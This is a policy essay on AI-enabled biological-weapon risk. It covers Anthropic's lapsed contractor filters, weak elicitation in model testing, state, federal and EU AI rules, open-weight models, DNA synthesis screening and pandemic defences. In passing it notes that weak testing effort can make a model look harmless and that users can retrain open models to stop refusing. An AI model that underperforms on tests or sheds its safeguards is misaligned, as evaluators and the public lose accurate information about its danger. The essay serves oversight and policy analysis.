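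This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the contractor platforms to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody did so while hiding their purpose, because the search relied on one AI model to recognise danger in what people wrote. A sample of 30 with no problem conversations is also consistent with as many as 35 or so among the full 378, although most people in those exercises were presumably doing what the company had asked.

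Anthropic learned of a smaller failure in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The larger gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, which rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company had been checking that its filters worked the same way on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but it had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. In August it raised the February rating to "low".

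The reason for the change in the rating matters more than the change itself. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had come to harm, but it learned that its description of its own safeguards had been wrong for months. It wrote that this discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. The February report had discussed at length how an attacker might defeat the filters, but the filters had not been running for these contractors at all. How well a filter protects the public therefore depends only partly on its success rate in tests, because the company also has to know that the filter is running wherever people can use the model.

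Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That doesn't mean rivals have had fewer failures. If the public punishes only the company that reports its mistakes, others will have less reason to look for theirs.

### How far to trust a developer's judgement

Anthropic's decisions about CB-2 now depend heavily on a few people's opinions. Three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so the average was 2, a score none of them chose. Small panels can also miss a minority view. If one in five qualified experts would give a model the top score, a panel of eight would include none of them about 17 percent of the time.

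There are reasons to keep panels small. Few people have the right expertise, and each exercise, like the planning trials, spreads some dangerous knowledge. But Anthropic could have more experts independently score the same written plans without adding participants.

Another weakness is poor elicitation, which means that a test fails to draw out everything a model can do. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the human participants had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time and a budget of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A million output tokens cost $50 at Mythos 5's price, much less than a few hours of a skilled scientist's time. In a separate version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and its average results improved on every measure. A well-funded weapons programme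 would spend more than $50, so the shorter test probably understates what it could get from the model.

Anthropic also did much of its testing on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, which it suspects had worse judgement than the finished model. Because poor judgement was a main reason for placing the model below CB-2, Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence. In response to the general worry about elicitation, it said that better instructions and tools fixed some of the weaknesses, but that the model still lacked ideas and knowledge even after persistent effort.

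More benchmarks like the current ones would not solve the problem. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's thresholds for the Virology Capabilities Test and two long virology tasks, as some earlier models had. Anthropic plans to drop another test because its automated grading can reject answers that might work and accept ones that would not. The company now calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. Expert opinion supplements them, but it is slow to collect and hard for others to reproduce.

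Outsiders also can't see all the evidence. The February report leaves out a section on safeguards, an appendix, and one of the ways an attacker might get help. As in 2023, there may be good reasons for the secrecy, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell which.

An independent reviewer with access to the hidden material can reduce this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a different danger, AI that speeds up research. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of this risk as "very low". Its public disagreement gave readers information they could not have got from the redacted report.

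Biology has had less of this checking. Outside firms helped design and grade Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, but the system card contains no independent conclusion about biological risk like the one METR wrote about automated research. In a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, SecureBio described how such a review could work. An assessor would see all the private data behind a judgement, ask the company further questions and publish its own conclusion about the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it had not done so for the August one.

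Independent reviewers would still have conflicts of interest if the company chose and paid them, and a thorough review takes time that a company may not have before a release. These are reasons to let reviewers publish without the company's approval and to arrange reviews early.

### What an outsider should ask to see

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting individual tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts and applied it first to chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. This would let a reader spot many of the problems with benchmarks, such as refusals that lower a score or a weak human baseline.

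A developer should also publish its threshold for stronger safeguards before testing a model, along with the test result that would count as crossing it. If the developer later changes the threshold's wording, it should say whether its current models would have crossed the old version. Anthropic's August report did not include such a statement, which would have been one of the most useful in the document.

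Readers should also ask which version of the model the company tested, how much time and money it spent trying to get good results, and how many people graded them. Individual scores are more informative than a median because they show whether the experts agreed. If a company relies on an older trial, it should explain why the result still applies to a much more capable model.

Evidence about safeguards should cover everyone who can use the model, including staff, contractors, exempt customers and people who reach it through another company's service. The developer should report how many dangerous requests the filters miss, how long it takes to fix a failure, and when it last checked that the filters were on for each group.

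Some of the answers will have to stay secret. For those, an outsider should ask for the name of an independent reviewer who has seen them, and for that reviewer's conclusion in the reviewer's own words.

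## Choosing rules for AI models

A developer can ignore an outsider's questions unless a law requires it to answer. In 2023, Amodei wanted Congress to create such obligations. Alongside his forecast, he recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, require companies to test and audit new models, and fund research on how to measure what models can do. All three recommendations have made some progress since, but no US law requires an AI model to pass a test for biological danger before release.

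### What became of the 2023 recommendations

The supply chain that Amodei described runs from the machines that make chips to the trained models on developers' servers. The US government tightened its limits on chip exports in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to China. Chip controls mainly affect states and companies that want to train their own models. A lone attacker only needs a finished model, so the security of model weights matters more for biological attacks. Amodei wanted "stringent cybersecurity standards" for storing weights. California now makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets the companies set the standard.

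Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wanted developers to test models at regular points during training and again before release, with the misuse of biology among the top priorities. A few days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would do this kind of testing. Amodei asked for a law that would make the tests compulsory and require models to pass them.

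President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In September 2026, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that no US policy requires anyone to assess frontier models or biological AI models for risks to national security. The physician and journalist Gounder (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic report* and added that no law had required Anthropic to build its filter or publish its report on the five cases of possible misuse.

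Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, should oversee the science of measurement. The agency now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. But testing is still slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, one of whom observed that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022.

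### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Biological weapons | Formal power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covers expert-level help with making or releasing one | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for general-purpose models | Covers easier attacks and more harmful ones | Yes |
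| Testing by the US and UK institutes | By agreement with companies | Both institutes work on biological risks | None |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Coverage depends on hacking ability | None in the order |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Companies should monitor biosecurity risks | None |

California's law has the most detailed published wording in the United States. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, among other ways. Fifty casualties is far fewer than the million deaths in some surveys of catastrophic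 risk, so the law covers much smaller attacks than those Amodei seems to have had in mind.

The law excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, which is similar to the idea of uplift. Because other general-purpose models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

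The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They may withhold sensitive details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

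Anthropic's recent history shows both the uses and the limits of these duties. A company that makes a material change to its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days, which could apply to rewording a danger threshold like CB-2. But the company does not have to say whether its existing models would have crossed the old threshold. The eleven months in which Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors would probably not count as a "critical safety incident", because such an incident requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. The law also does not count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, and much of the contractors' work was of that kind.

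New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, concludes that the amended act closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences. New York gives its financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could add detail faster than a legislature can. It can also accept federal standards in place of the state's rules for reporting incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

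Both state laws could be short-lived. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not enacted. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override some state laws for a limited time, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable let the European Commission start enforcing those rules a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, even if they publish the weights. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who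 sign it must always assess four dangers, one of which is biological weapons. That danger includes both making attacks easier for more people and making them more harmful. The Commission can fine a developer and, as a last resort, order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

The US order of 2 June 2026 instead asks developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the order light-touch and focused on computer security. Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the order covers models based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was dangerous only in biology could therefore escape review. That gap may matter little for leading general-purpose models,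 which tend to be good at both computer security and biology, but it could matter for a model tuned for biology.

The National Security Agency runs the classified tests for this review, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. Officials have good reason to keep test questions about weapons secret, but they could publish which dangers they test for and what happens when a model does badly.

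The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, includes biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor their models for. Companies should also have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", which is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

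In December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that their plans must cover biosecurity. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and release several more models before an auditor reported on any of them.

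### From promises to licences

Voluntary commitments are quick to make and easy to revise as tests improve. Six competitors signed the accord on the same day and had dates for their first steps about two months later, while New York's bill took effect about 18 months after it passed. But a company can also abandon a commitment quickly, and commitments bind only the companies that make them. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models did not sign the accord.

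A duty to publish assessments makes it harder for a company to drop its promises unnoticed, and gives outsiders something to check. It adds little work, because the leading developers already write such documents. But California lets each company choose its own danger thresholds. A developer can comply with the law by following a lax plan, yet get into trouble for falling short of a strict one, so companies might respond by promising less.

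Government testers have no product to sell and may know things about real attackers that companies don't. CAISI reached agreements in May 2026 to test early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. These agreements give the government no power to block a model, though a company that released one against the testers' advice would have to explain that decision if something went wrong.

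The time allowed limits what testers can learn. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). In 30 days, testers can ask a model thousands of questions and have experts question it, but they can't run a laboratory trial as long as Active Site's. A short review before release therefore has to rely on the kinds of evidence that are least useful for judging whether beginners would succeed.

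Licensing would make it illegal to release a powerful model until an authority had approved it. Amodei's 2023 proposal that models should have to pass tests before release comes close to this. The June order rules out compulsory licences or permits, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. One argument for licensing is that it is the only one of these choices that can reliably stop a careless company before it does harm.

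A licence needs a pass mark, but nobody has a test that separates AI models that would enable a biological attack from those that would not. Aviation regulators, by comparison, can draw on decades of crashes and near misses. A regulator that refused every model whose danger it could not rule out might have had to refuse most leading models since 2025, at least without strong safeguards, while one that refused only models proved dangerous would have approved all of them. Licensing also gives officials power to favour one company over another. For now, it makes more sense to base a licence on working safeguards than on a model's measured ability, because testers can check more directly whether a filter works.

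Vetted access applies different rules to different users. Anthropic, for example, lets approved biomedical researchers use Mythos instead of Fable. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include monitoring for unusual use and access that depends on the level of risk. A government could set common rules for who qualifies, so that scientists would not have to apply to each company and rejected applicants could not try another.

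Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but it is much worse at establishing what they intend. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that judging whether research belongs to a weapons programme would take evidence about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and about the country. Even someone who gets around a company's restrictions might be doing secret weapons work or might just be a scientist who wants the best tools. Vetting is therefore more useful for keeping out novices with no institution than for catching a state programme with laboratories and credentials.

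### Models that anyone can download

Almost everything in these rules depends on the developer controlling its model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses that control, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Amodei warned the Senate in writing that bad actors might repurpose open models if powerful enough ones became available. Such models are now available. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but both outscore expert virologists on written questions.

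Rules for the leading companies therefore mostly delay public access to new abilities. If open models are nine months behind, a safeguard can keep a new ability from the public for about nine months, after which anyone can download a model with much the same ability. Governments can use that time to test what the ability means in practice and to prepare other defences. Safeguards also keep some of their value afterwards, since running a very large model takes expensive equipment and some skill, and many people will use whichever chatbot is most convenient, although inconvenience is least likely to deter a determined attacker.

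A rule that compares each new AI model only with its predecessors can let a large risk build up in small steps. Suppose each new open model makes biological attacks 5 percent more likely than they were with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, and the rule would approve every one, yet after ten releases the risk is 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). California avoids this problem by comparing AI with other sources of information, though a state may struggle to enforce its law against a foreign company.

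Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a user to recover. The best public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models kept their other abilities. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had. But they could still use such information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering may also work less well in larger models, which can infer some of what was left out. It seems worth doing for any open-weight model, but nobody has shown that it would make a frontier model safe to release.

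Another answer is to test an open model as an attacker would use it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and only slightly better in biology than existing open models. This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses, because refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and judging a model partly against other open models allows the gradual rise described above.

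Developers could also keep their most capable models closed, or wait to publish them until others have studied a similar closed model for some months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek set limits on its open-source models in December 2026, according to a headline in The News International. A delay is the easiest limit to defend, because developers can shorten it if testing finds little danger. Developers can't take back a published model, so publishing one calls for stronger evidence of safety than releasing it through a company's own service.

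Open models also have large benefits. Researchers can examine them without a company's permission, hospitals can run them without sending patients' data elsewhere, and customers can use them instead of relying on a few large firms. A country that banned them would lose many of these benefits, and people there would still download foreign models. Limits would work much better if the United States and China both adopted them. Because the best open models are Chinese, an agreement would be more valuable but also harder to reach.

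### Who pays for the restrictions

Filters also hinder legitimate scientists, because they most often block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which produce vaccines and treatments. Gounder's sources pointed out that some of the people Anthropic banned may have been legitimate researchers trying to get the same help that American and European scientists receive. Companies can count the dangerous answers they block, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much useful research the restrictions delay or prevent. Vetting shifts part of this burden onto scientists without a well-known employer, and checking for misuse requires companies to keep records of what people ask.

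Safety testing also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.4 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 38 percent for one that earns $5 million. California deals with this by placing the main duties only on large companies. But a small developer can also release a dangerous model, and the law's introduction acknowledges that this may require further legislation. Publicly funding the tests would be better than exempting small developers, because their models would still be tested at no cost to them.

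Rules can also strengthen the companies that help to write them. Under the accord, the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and the text allows its measures to be made law later. Six of the largest companies in the industry may therefore end up writing requirements for their future competitors. David Sacks had this danger in mind when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and it can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. People who run large companies naturally think of safety in terms of what large companies have, such as audit departments and board committees. Smaller developers, open-source groups and independent scientists should have a place in those meetings.

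Companies that build specialised biological models have so far faced few of these costs. Earlier in 2026, researchers from several universities warned that these companies often release new models without basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). California's law would not usually cover these models, because it applies only to models designed for a wide range of tasks.

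### Acting on a forecast

A safety rule has to rest on a judgement of what might happen, because waiting for proof may mean waiting for a disaster. How likely the danger has to be before a rule is worthwhile depends on what the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent an average of $20 billion a year in harm if the forecast is right, and none if it is wrong. The rule is then worthwhile if the forecast has more than a 5 percent chance of being right. If attackers could get half of the same help from open models, the rule would prevent only $10 billion a year in harm, and the forecast would need more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

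Waiting for better evidence takes longer than it seems. The Active Site trial's sessions ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If a legislature had passed a bill immediately and the law had taken effect 18 months later, as in New York, it would have come into force in August 2027. By then, two years after the trial, hardly anyone would still have been using the models it tested.

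This reasoning can make almost any restriction look worthwhile if the assumed disaster is large enough, and forecasters disagree about the chance of an epidemic by factors of a hundred or more. Some forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Bettelheim and Owens also reported, 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons or will within two to three years. In 2023, Amodei also gave a period of two to three years. If forecasters postpone the date each year, their forecasts could support a temporary rule indefinitely.

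Because this forecast is so uncertain, governments should begin with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, such as publishing assessments, testing models before release and checking that safeguards are on. Measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a general licensing system, need stronger evidence. Releasing a very capable open-weight model is also hard to undo, so developers, as well as governments, should be cautious when making that decision.

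### Rules that tighten or lapse

A legislature can specify in the rule what future evidence would make it stricter and what evidence would end it, so that neither side could change the standard after seeing the results.

Current laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, which is easy to check but doesn't measure what a model can do in biology. The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched three years later with an eighth as many, well below California's threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

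A benchmark would be a poor trigger for strict rules. Leading models surpassed the expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 and are unlikely to fall below it, so strict rules tied to that score would have taken effect then and probably never lapsed. Benchmarks are better for deciding which models need a closer look. A laboratory trial with beginners comes closer to testing the forecast.

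Suppose the law required an independent trial of this kind every year. Safeguards would become stricter if the trial showed that AI enabled at least 5 more beginners in every 100 to finish, and the rule would lapse if the trial ruled out a benefit that large. In the Active Site trial, the plausible effect ran from about 10 fewer finishers per 100 to about 7 more. That result would have met neither condition, so the rule would have stayed as it was. To narrow the margin of error to 5 percentage points, the researchers would have needed roughly 200 people in each group instead of 77. A rule that can lapse only on good evidence therefore needs funding for trials large enough to provide that evidence.

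Such a rule would also need protection against manipulation. A developer that ran its own trial could make its model look harmless by not trying hard to get good results from it, so someone else should run the trial, using a version of the model without safeguards. The trial should also include the best open-weight models. If beginners did as well with those as with the leading closed models, stricter filters on the closed ones would achieve little, and the government would do better to put its effort elsewhere.

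The law must also specify what happens to the rule if nobody runs the trial. If the rule lapsed, its opponents could end it by cutting the testing budget, but if it continued indefinitely, its supporters would have no reason to pay for a test that might end it. A reasonable compromise would keep the rule for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then require the legislature to vote on it again.

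## Choosing protections that do not depend on the AI model

A safeguard on an AI model protects the public only from people who use that model. DNA suppliers' checks, disease surveillance and vaccines work the same way no matter which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

If Amodei was right, these protections become more valuable, but they also have to work better to keep the danger from growing. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people set out to cause an epidemic and 10 of them work out how. A check on materials that stops half of those 10 prevents five attempts. If AI raises the 10 to 100, the same check prevents 50 attempts, but the other 50 people get past it, ten times as many as before. The check would have to stop 95 percent of the 100 to bring that number back to five.

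AI could affect the other barriers too. RAND analysts think it might weaken operational and motivational barriers as well as technical ones, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

### How synthesis screening works

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and some make their own with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA. Researchers need these materials for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. Synthesis screening means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is.

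A screening program compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and, if the program flags the order, checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The supplier keeps records and reports suspicious orders so that investigators can trace who bought what.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), three staff members of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, set out goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Suppliers and governments should also disclose too little for an attacker to find the weak points easily. This secrecy makes it hard for the public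 to judge how well a supplier screens, so a government body has to test suppliers and keep the details private.

### Who has to screen

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, and it was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the Biden administration required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to revise or replace that framework. Two months later, his administration warned in its AI Action Plan that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens, but replacing the framework took much longer.

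The White House published its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must generally run only jobs that a verified service has authorised.

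The biggest change is in enforcement. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance under the 2024 framework. NIST will now test them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

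The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. But he also said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. A future administration could also revise the policy, because it is not a law.

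Because the policy works through federal funding, it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither had become law by mid-November. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will have to be reintroduced. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its term.

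Amodei supports such a law. In June 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that screen have a commercial reason to sign, since they now compete with companies that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks of making screening compulsory. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture, and notes that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper.

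Screening is still voluntary in Britain and the European Union.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Published in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
| United States, bills in Congress | Not passed | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
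| European Union | Mandatory screening proposed in the Biotech Act | Nobody yet under EU law |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses both buyers and sellers. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported that Britain was planning tighter control of AI in gene synthesis by August 2026. In the EU, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement in June on the directive, but the accompanying regulation, which would require screening, still appears to be under negotiation.

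American rules may lead to screening abroad before other countries pass their own rules. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to the US market, which would spread the practice faster than a treaty could.

### What screening costs and what it is worth

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), the most detailed published estimate, compares three policies over ten years. The benefits are the harm avoided from accidents and deliberate misuse. The costs include compliance and the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes or drives out of the EU.

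| Policy | Average net benefit a year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

In the European figures, mandatory screening is estimated to be about four times as valuable as screening tied to funding, because each supplier that screens adds more protection when nearly all the others do too. The new US policy resembles screening tied to funding. The figures don't transfer directly to the United States, where the government funds a different share of research, but they suggest that much of the possible benefit still depends on Congress making screening mandatory.

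RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening produces €6 of benefits for every €1 it costs. A net benefit of €4.6 billion then implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year and benefits of about €5.5 billion. Even if the benefits were overestimated nearly sixfold, the policy would not lose money. Franz and colleagues cite a British analysis with a lower ratio, about £3.50 for every £1.

These ratios depend on how likely a biological disaster is, which remains very uncertain. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, also helped fund the study. However, RAND Europe chose some high cost figures. For example, it assumed that checking a flagged order costs €100, while some companies report customer checks for about $20. But it did not fully count the long-term effects on innovation, which could make the true cost higher.

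Screening also needs constant updating. Joshua and colleagues write that technical advances, including more capable AI agents, may leave many current methods inadequate without further work. They are optimistic about the improvements under way but admit that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would shift their effort elsewhere. When the experts judged that safeguards and mandatory DNA checks together would remove most of the risk added by AI, they were therefore assuming that screening keeps up.

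### Oversight of high-risk research

Some legitimate experiments make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how it might evolve or how to defend against it. An accident could release the altered pathogen, and the published results could help someone who wants to cause harm. Publishing the results becomes more dangerous if AI helps less skilled people understand and use them.

In July 2026 the White House published a policy that stops federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also ends support for some research abroad and expands independent review of other potentially dangerous studies.

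The ban mostly does not cover purely computational research, even when that research produces designs for new biological agents. It applies once a researcher proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. This line is sensible if physical work is the main barrier, because banning computer models would also stop a great deal of harmless research, but it is less reassuring if AI makes the physical work easier. The White House plans to set up a group of officials from several agencies to follow developments in AI and biology, which would help it decide whether to move the line.

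Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). When rules are vague, a cautious university may drop a useful study that they would have allowed. Like the screening policy, this one works through federal funding, so it has little effect on privately funded work.

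### Defences against outbreaks of any origin

Governments can also reduce the harm from an epidemic after it starts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccine development, hospital readiness and other preparations for a future pandemic, whether natural or man-made.

Disease surveillance aims to detect an outbreak while it is still small, for example by testing hospital patients or wastewater for unusual infections. Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier comes when there are an eighth as many cases. Britain published a new approach to surveillance in July 2026, alongside a progress report, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

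Protective equipment such as masks and respirators can let health workers and other essential staff keep working before anyone has identified the pathogen. The best-known large trial of masks in ordinary life covered about 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. Abaluck and colleagues found that promoting masks raised their use from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. The effect was modest, but most people in the villages still went without masks, and well-fitted respirators filter much better than the cloth and surgical masks used in the trial.

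Ventilation and air filters remove airborne germs from a room without requiring anyone inside to change their behaviour. Installing them in schools, offices and hospitals is expensive, and researchers have much stronger evidence that they clean the air than that they would prevent a given number of infections in an epidemic. But cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu in ordinary years, so building owners would benefit somewhat even without a pandemic.

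The evidence of a large effect is strongest for vaccines. Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. The first vaccines arrived almost a year after scientists identified the virus. Faster development would save more lives, so governments pay for vaccine methods that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus. Treatments help people who are already infected, but developers may need to create new ones if existing drugs don't work against the new pathogen.

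AI may speed up some of this work. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen its resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million (roughly $400 million) in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, the lab would justify its cost by saving about 50 lives.

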